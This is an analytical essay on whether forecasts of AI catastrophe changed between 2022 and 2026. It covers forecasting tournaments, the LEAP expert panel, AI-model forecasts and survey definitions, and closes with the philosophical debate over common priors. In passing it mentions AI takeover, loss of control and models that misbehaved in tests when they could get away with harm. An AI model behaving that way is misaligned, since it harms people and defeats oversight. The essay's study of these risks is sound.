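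In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. Gowers mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now considers this a "layer-1" argument, one that comes to mind first and that people who know the subject have long been able to answer. In 2026, he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and decided to study the question properly. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours, found it better than reviews had suggested, and now wants others to take the problem seriously too.

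Events as well as arguments contributed to this change. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had announced a move from mathematics into AI safety, which prompted Gowers to look into the subject. Gowers had also learned disturbing details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Gowers mostly describes working through objections and replies that had been available for years. Gowers remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk, and gives no estimate that would show how much the reading changed Gowers's view.

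The trust formula shows roughly how much such reading could matter. Suppose a reader has a fallback estimate of 0.1% and reads an argument that implies a 50% chance of catastrophe. If their trust in the argument rises from 1% to 10%, their estimate rises from 0.6% to 5.1%, even if they have learned nothing new about any AI system.

Such a large change is justified only if the reader would rarely find a case like this convincing when it was wrong. A skilled author can make a false conclusion persuasive, and a reader who has just seen their own objections fail may not yet know better ones. If a sound argument is only twice as likely as an unsound one to survive the reader's scrutiny, their trust in this argument should rise from 1% to about 2%, and their estimate from 0.6% to 1.1%.

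## Whether the evidence of 2022 to 2026 moved the estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. By September 2026, OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. People on every side of the argument watched AI improve over those four years, which makes the period a rough natural experiment. If estimates of catastrophe depend mostly on priors, they should have barely moved, and the gap between the worried and the unworried should remain. If the evidence matters, estimates should have moved and perhaps converged.

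The experiment is rough because a lot else changed at the same time, including politics, press coverage and the people researchers surveyed. Estimates can also move without converging. If two people read the evidence the same way, both their estimates move by the same number of bits, so the gap in bits stays the same.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI progress surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters more. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that occurred.

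| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65, or six bits of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. They probably weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If that improvement alone determined all four results, together they would provide little more evidence than the one or two bits from any single result.

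Even six bits of evidence favoring the experts over the superforecasters would do little to change a neutral listener's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose that in 2022 the listener trusted both groups equally and averaged their median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, to get 7%. If the listener now trusted the experts 65 times as much as the superforecasters, that estimate would rise to just under 12%, a change of less than one bit. With a more realistic ratio of 3 to 1, it would rise to 9.5%.

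This calculation also assumes that a group that was right about benchmarks is more likely to be right about catastrophe. The tournament results don't support that assumption. Across participants, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give noticeably higher or lower estimates than the rest. This isn't conclusive, because the questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, and someone could understand AI very well and still misjudge the price of hydrogen.

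The superforecasters made larger errors on AI, but overall only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts were more over-optimistic than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

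Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. This partly vindicates the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who tended to assume that the world changes slowly. That assumption works well for most subjects but failed badly for AI benchmarks, so forecasters have to decide which of the two catastrophe more closely resembles.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

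People continued to underestimate AI progress even after seeing several years of rapid advances. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

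| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
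| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The first two forecasts were more bullish than most. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks his main mistake was expecting a return to the slower trend from before 2024. His early forecasts often lay halfway between that trend and the faster one, which continued.

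The researchers gave their date of 2054 in a December 2024 survey, and within two years it proved 28 years too late. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) seem to have done better, with a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. But their question also counted AI that substantially helped people solve a Millennium problem, which is easier than solving one alone.

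Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. However, Todd seems to have been too optimistic about the revenue of the leading AI companies, for which his median forecast was $225 billion by the end of 2026. So sceptics who thought AI would improve slowly were wrong, but those who thought the economy would absorb it slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have been right so far.

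### A panel that answered twice

The simplest way to find out whether people changed their minds is to ask them the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute can do this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

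The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, in the eighth wave of the panel survey. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

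Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved almost twice as far, so the gap narrowed from 0.36 points to 0.17. We would expect this if shared evidence were reducing the influence of different priors. But the change was modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Superforecasters used to expect advanced AI later than experts did, and now expect it slightly sooner. Wave 8 defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also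 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

The AGI question was new, so these answers can't show how far anyone's timeline moved. But in 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The wording and some of the people differ, but at least some of the change is probably real. Four years of evidence seem to have removed most of the two groups' disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

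### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panel directly about catastrophe. The event, almost the same as the one used in the 2022 tournament, was AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of all people within five years. The panel gave an overall estimate and one for each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

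The table gives the median expert's answers. The scenario answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall figures come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall estimate | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

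The tournament's AI experts gave this event a 12% chance by 2100, which is 1.4 bits above LEAP's median of 5%. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in the kinds of expert surveyed than from a fall in experts' estimates during four years in which AI advanced faster than they expected. LEAP's panel includes many computer scientists, economists and industry leaders who would probably never have joined a four-month tournament about human extinction. In bits, the panel's median is roughly halfway between the medians of the tournament's experts and its superforecasters.

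It would be more useful to know how much remains of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters, which was 2.6 bits for this event. The institute's two articles give catastrophe medians from wave 9 for experts only, but they compare the groups on a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, so the superforecasters were half a bit *more* worried. Both groups also thought there was an even chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

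They may still disagree about global catastrophe, since the two camps in the 2023 collaboration were far closer on milder outcomes than on extinction. The panel's written comments suggest that they do. Forecasters of all kinds agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement in 2021.

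### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

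The median forecast for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a range of 2.4 bits.

Different priors alone might explain that 2.4-bit range. The models were probably trained on much the same text, they can all search the same web, and none has private conversations with worried researchers.

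The four forecasts may also differ because each model picks its own searches and may have read different evidence. Each model gave only one forecast and might answer differently if asked again, so noise could account for some of the range. The range could also be too narrow, because companies train their models to sound reasonable, which may discourage extreme answers, and because the models can read what human forecasters have written. Their 12.3% by 2100 is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, though this may be a coincidence.

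In a better experiment, researchers would switch off search, give every model the same file of evidence and ask each model the same question hundreds of times. The variation among one model's answers would measure noise, and any remaining difference between models would come from their training. Researchers could then ask again without the file to get something close to each model's prior. This can't be done with people, because they can't forget what they have read. But the model's prior would still include whatever it had learned about AI risk in training, so the result would depend on where we draw the line between prior and evidence.

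The models' forecasts also differ from those of human experts, with a median for 2050 that is 1.6 bits above the 2% LEAP's experts gave a few months earlier. The models' forecasts deserve some weight because a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting. But people have mostly tested accuracy on ordinary questions with answers in the near future.

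Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says this accuracy might decline on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. When the institute tested AI forecasters on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are harder still. A party may win because the economy is already in trouble, so a crash after its victory wouldn't show that the victory caused it.

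Both problems affect forecasts about AI risk. On the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than AIRO's models had predicted, their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The increase may reflect the effects they predict from faster progress, but it may also reflect other things they associate with it, such as fierce competition between companies.

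Alexander's other example is AI progress, which forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it did so in September. One such surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Any forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 depends partly on how capable AI will be by then, so it may also underestimate AI progress.

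### Why the surveys do not form one series

Other surveys have produced much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. These figures are 6.5 bits apart, nearly as far apart as the two camps of 2023, but disagreement need not account for much of the difference.

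Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. LEAP's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The smaller disaster in LEAP's ninth wave is much closer to Saeri and colleagues' definition, and also has a $100 billion threshold. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this smaller disaster more likely than not by 2050.

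The statistics also differ. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The 21.5% figure also assumes no new precautions, and it falls to 12% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Finally, people could nominate themselves for the study, and they rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm, especially for risks with no historical base rate, such as misaligned AI. This result resembles those of the tournament and the collaboration.

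Surveys of AI researchers have their own problems. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the closest thing to a long series, having run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, as quoted in AlexChalk's (2025) request for newer surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. LEAP's experts also gave 5%, but for a different event, with a deadline.

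| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | Median 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | None | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 5% |
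| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | Median 12.3% |

These estimates fall, rise, fall and rise again within four years. Each change of direction coincides with a change in the people giving the estimates, the event they were estimating, or both.

Questions about attitudes can mislead in the same way. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. For most, it was not extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results don't conflict, and they don't show that researchers became more afraid of extinction. Someone may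 want to slow AI down because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, or because a 2% chance of catastrophe seems too high.

Even specialists can misread a survey question. LEAP's first report included a question about what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can be very different, since someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The blogger titotal explained the mistake and the institute corrected it, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

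More details disappear when people repeat the results. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described Saeri and colleagues' finding as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would also have counted. Saeri and colleagues wrote that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, although that was the AI experts' median and about eight times the superforecasters' median. When the institute announced AIRO, it wrote that Dario Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, but his answer had mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline.

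### Evidence about speed and evidence about danger

Most of the evidence in these four years was about how fast AI advances, and people's views of that did change. The panel's answers in wave 9 roughly indicate how much this should affect estimates of catastrophe. For the median expert, going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would raise the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%, or by 2.4 bits.

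Nobody was that certain in either direction, so the real effect should be smaller. Consider an expert who accepts those two figures, treats progress as either slow or rapid, and has raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. The expert's estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, or by about one bit. Someone can therefore admit to having been badly wrong about the speed of AI and still have good reason to change their p(doom) only slightly.

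Forecasters can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about its risks, which helps explain why the disagreement over catastrophe persisted through so much news. In 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's participants agreed more about what AI would do in the near future than about the risks. In 2023, the two camps largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but still finished 7.7 bits apart on existential catastrophe. The superforecasters in LEAP now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, yet about 70% of them expect AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

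News about the speed of AI progress can also change when people expect a disaster more than how likely they think one is. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than the 10–20% chance of a deadly AI takeover that Christiano gave in 2023, but it doesn't include a probability. He may think a takeover is more likely than before, or he may think the overall risk is the same but some of it falls in the next few years instead of the 2030s or 2040s.

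Evidence about danger would have to show what capable systems do when they could get away with harming people, and whether people can regain control after a serious failure. Some evidence of this kind has appeared since 2022, mostly from models that misbehaved in tests, but the two sides interpret it in opposite ways.

None of these surveys asked the same people about the same catastrophe before and after the rapid progress of recent years. LEAP could do so by repeating its ninth wave. The experts' answers to the two scenarios imply that if AI in 2030 can do everything the rapid scenario describes, and nothing else has changed their minds, the median expert should put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 10%. If the median is still 5%, either the experts have learned something reassuring about AI or their 2026 answers poorly predicted how they would react.

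## Whether rational people can start from different priors

By 2026, experts and superforecasters largely agreed about how fast AI would advance, but people still disagreed about how likely catastrophe was. If different priors explain the remaining disagreement, someone who puts the probability at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% might both be reasoning perfectly. That follows only if rational people may start from different priors, which economists and philosophers have debated for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They usually use "prior" in the broad sense of Aumann's theorem, which includes likelihoods.

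### The case for a common prior

In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi published a theory of games in which players are unsure about one another. He assumed that the players' probabilities differ only because they have learned different things. Aumann named this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine and defended it in 1987, arguing that probabilities should depend on information, so two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, if LeCun and Hubinger had read, seen and heard the same things all their lives, a ten-bit gap between their estimates would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake.

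The assumption also helps economists predict what people will do. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, illustrates this with a game in which Ann and Bob each choose to yield or fight. Each gets 4 if both yield and nothing if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 5 and the other gets 1. With different priors, Ann can be certain that Bob will yield while Bob is certain that Ann will. Both then fight and get nothing, although each chose best given their beliefs. With a common prior, they can't both be certain and wrong. Aumann proved that rational players who share a prior reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which nobody expects to gain by choosing differently, given what they know.

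That is a good reason for economists to like the common prior assumption, but it doesn't show that rationality requires it. Economics could also function without it. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once people's priors may differ. Hédoin considers Aumann's defence purely formal, and suggests that a common prior makes more sense as a description of people who expect others to reason as they do.

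Aumann's main argument is appealing because it is hard to say what, other than information, should affect a probability. But he assumes that information is enough to determine a probability, which his critics deny.

### The case against

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. In Savage's theory of rational choice, each person's tastes and probabilities are both derived from that person's own decisions. The theory doesn't require two people to have the same probabilities, just as it doesn't require them to have the same tastes.

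Someone's decisions alone can't fully separate their beliefs from their tastes. Suppose they would give up at most one unit of wealth to prevent a catastrophe. They may think it has a 10% chance of happening and would cost them 10 units, or a 1% chance and would cost them 100. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Robin Hanson acknowledges that an economist could therefore assume common priors and attribute every difference to tastes, or assume common tastes and attribute every difference to priors. But Hanson thinks we mean different things by "unlikely" and "unimportant", so we can't simply trade one for the other. This seems right for AI, since someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance is making a claim about the world, not just caring less about extinction.

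Morris also discusses what may be the most persuasive objection, which is that people publicly agree to disagree all the time, although Aumann's theorem implies that people with a common prior never could. This is strong evidence that the common prior assumption describes real people badly, but weaker evidence about what rationality requires, because people might be making mistakes.

Faruk Gul's objection, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), is about what a prior is. If economists' models describe only what people believe now, including what they believe about each other, then nobody ever held the prior, and it is unclear what it means for people to share it. The prior could instead be a belief that people really held at some earlier time, but Gul considers that reading distinctly non-Bayesian. The problem is obvious with AI, since nobody had an opinion about superintelligence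 before learning anything at all.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond by restating the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Roughly, under the best-known test of this kind, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior unless there is some bet on which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit.

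People can bet on the end of the world if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance and a worried person gives it 20%. The sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person will repay $115 if the deadline passes without a catastrophe. Ignoring interest, the sceptic expects to get back $112.70, while the worried person expects to repay only $92. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. He paid $100 and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If both sides of such a bet expect to profit, and this is common knowledge, their beliefs can't have come from a common prior. The common prior assumption is therefore meaningful even if nobody ever held such a prior, but this test can't show that people's beliefs ought to be consistent with one.

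### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, uses the origins of priors to try to show that rational people ought to share them. If you learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back. If you are more optimistic than your sister only because you happened to inherit different genes, your optimism seems hard to defend for much the same reason.

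In standard models, everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can ask how likely they were to end up with a different one. Hanson therefore builds a larger model, in which each possibility pairs a way the world might be with a list of who has which prior. A *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what a person would find reasonable to believe before learning which prior they or anyone else had received. Hanson doesn't assume that people share a pre-prior.

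He does assume that each person's pre-prior and prior fit together, which he calls the *pre-rationality condition*. Someone who starts from their pre-prior and then learns who received which prior must arrive at the prior they actually have. For person *i* and any event E,

*q*ᵢ(E given *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(E)

where *q*ᵢ is the person's pre-prior and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are everyone's priors.

The left side includes everyone's priors, but the right side includes only person *i*'s own. So once I know my own prior, yours gives me no further information about E. My own prior must be informative, though. If I would have had a higher prior for E in some situation, I must believe that E is more likely in that situation.

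Suppose our priors had been swapped. By the condition, the probability of E given the original assignment is my prior for E, and its probability given the swapped assignment is yours. If I think the swap would not have changed how likely E was, the two priors must be equal. So people who agree that the process that assigned their priors had nothing to do with the truth must have the same prior.

In Hanson's main example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and both attribute the disagreement to their priors. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must think that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's prior doesn't track the truth in this way. Genes can't explain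 this difference between the priors, because the rules of inheritance treat both astronomers alike and don't depend on the size of the universe.

The same argument applies to AI. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Erin gets a prior of 2% for catastrophe and Frank gets 20%, or the reverse. The coin lands heads, which gives Erin 2% and Frank 20%.

The pre-rationality condition requires Erin's pre-prior to give catastrophe a 2% chance if the coin lands heads and a 20% chance if it lands tails. She must therefore believe the coin carries information about AI. Frank must believe this too, but in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule gives the chances of tails that each would have to accept.

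| | Chance of tails if catastrophe is coming | Chance of tails if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A coin unrelated to AI | 50% | 50% |
| Erin's pre-prior | 91% | 45% |
| Frank's pre-prior | 9% | 55% |

Erin and Frank can satisfy the condition with different priors only if they disagree about the coin, and each has to believe that it was somehow biased in their favor. This disagreement is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title. If both accept that it was an ordinary coin, they can't both keep the priors it gave them and satisfy the condition.

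Someone who trusts their own prior in this way will also expect new evidence to bring others closer to their view. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. On average, Erin, whose prior is 2%, expects the result to lower Frank's estimate from 20% to about 15%, while Frank expects it to raise Erin's from 2% to about 2.8%. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) reports an experiment that found this pattern. When two people had different priors, each expected evidence to move the other toward their own view, though they took too little account of how good the evidence was. When they had the same prior, neither expected evidence to move the other in a particular direction. So if someone is confident that events will prove them right, we learn little from that except which prior they hold.

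### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, objects that some reasoners know their origins were faulty. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes Dai's example. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the robot knows this. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that the programmer's toss is evidence of how other coins behave, which is absurd.

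Hanson replied that pre-rationality requires only that people take account of information about how they were created, not that their creator was rational. For example, someone who learns the laws of inheritance should discard the part of their optimism that comes from their own genes and move towards the species average. One can apply his condition after including such background knowledge.

Dai also asked how anyone could become pre-rational, which is harder to answer. Hanson suggested adopting whatever the pre-prior implies. But Erin has to construct her pre-prior using her current beliefs. If she and Frank each estimate how likely catastrophe was before the coin toss, she will say 2% and he will say 20%. They will then agree that the coin was irrelevant but disagree as much as before. Erin still violates the condition, but only because of what she would have believed if the coin had landed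 tails. The condition shows that her beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them to change.

Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with Dai's robot, even though it breaks no law of probability. He doesn't know how the repair should work. In one of his examples, cosmic rays sometimes alter a robot's beliefs, and its builders could program it to restore the old ones whenever it finds signs of a hit. This works because the builders decided in advance what the undamaged beliefs were, whereas people have no undamaged set to restore. Demski also wonders why anyone should defer to pre-priors, since nobody has ever held one.

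In the discussion that followed, Hanson answered that no one should expect a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point. He said that researchers have to identify requirements of rationality one at a time, and that he was proposing a new one. That is a fair defence of the paper, but Erin and Frank still don't know what probability to assign.

They might average 2% and 20% to get 11%. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By this score, 11% does better than a prior chosen by the coin, on average over heads and tails, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Some other number might do better than 11%. One participant in the discussion thought that replacing one baseless prior with an average of baseless priors was wasted effort. It isn't entirely wasted, because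 averaging removes the noise that the coin added, but it can't add knowledge that neither prior contained.

Erin could also object that 2% has the best expected score by her own estimate, so she should expect a change to 11% to make her worse off. The same is true of any other specific number. But as *Reflective Bayesianism* points out, a Bayesian can believe that someone else has a better prior without knowing what it is, just as someone who can't factor a large number can trust a program that does. So Erin can consistently believe that her prior needs improving, even if she can't yet say in which direction.

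Dai also objected that the argument proves too much, because chance shapes people's values as well as their priors. If people have to disregard the accidents that shaped their priors, perhaps they should disregard those that shaped their values too, and then everyone should want the same things. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, while values are about the person who has them. This distinction is reasonable, and it also answers Morris's question about tastes. It is less clear for AI than for astronomy, because some definitions of catastrophe depend on value judgments, such as whether a future run by AI systems would necessarily be bad.

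Yudkowsky rejects a more basic part of the argument. In Demski's summary, Yudkowsky thinks you shouldn't give up a prior just because you find a bias in the process that created it, since no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps. His essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* explains that people can only examine their minds by using them. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If you began by treating every proportion of red as equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you knew that the urn began with ten of each colour, it is 7/11. You can't learn from the draws which assumption to begin with. A mind might even believe that whatever has worked before will fail next time, and defend that rule by saying it has never worked before.

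Yudkowsky thinks priors can still be criticized, and he examines his own by asking how his brain came about. He argues that natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at reasoning. This gives people some reason to trust their sense that the future will resemble the past, but very little reason to trust their sense of how superintelligence would behave, because being right about that never helped their ancestors survive.

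He is probably correct that nobody can reason from outside every prior, but Hanson's argument doesn't require anyone to. Erin can see with her present mind that the coin was irrelevant, and that is enough to make her uncomfortable with her beliefs. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a similar case, in which a drunk programmer set an AI's level of optimism by hitting the number keys at random. The AI could end up expecting anything from world-ending danger everywhere to heaven. Learning corrects the bias on everything the AI can observe, but not on what it doesn't know. If the AI knew this history and still felt sure about the end of the world, it would be making a mistake it could have noticed.

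### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

Philosophers have had a parallel debate, mostly without mathematics. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational degree of belief in any claim, while *permissivism* is the view that it sometimes allows more than one.

Roger White defended uniqueness in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) with a thought experiment. Suppose the evidence in a trial made it rational to believe that the defendant was guilty and equally rational to believe the opposite. A juror could then skip the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The juror would be sure to hold a rational belief, and would seem no less likely to be right than after weighing the evidence. White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs, since this would be a ridiculous way to reach a verdict.

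Thomas Kelly's "Evidence Can Be Permissive" (2013) draws on William James's idea that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, so someone who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably wait for more evidence before believing anything. This works well for yes-or-no beliefs, but it is harder to see how it could justify both a 0.1% and a 20% probability of catastrophe, because a probability can be too low as well as too high. Kelly also doubts that someone who is very slightly more confident than another person with the same evidence must be unreasonable. That seems right, but it would excuse a gap of only a fraction of a bit, far less than the seven bits at issue here.

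Miriam Schoenfield gave a more ambitious defence in "Permission to Believe" (2014). She thinks that people have different *epistemic standards*, or rules for forming opinions from evidence, and that more than one set can be rational. People regard their own standards as a better guide to the truth than the alternatives, so they would refuse White's pill, which might give them a belief their own standards don't support.

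Schoenfield's defence covers people who discover that their opinions depend on an accident. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that he would probably have rejected if he had studied at Harvard instead of Oxford, even though students at both places knew the arguments. On her view, Cohen can keep his belief if the evidence permits both answers and he is confident that he applied his own standards correctly. If studying at Oxford was likely to have made him misapply them, he should become less confident.

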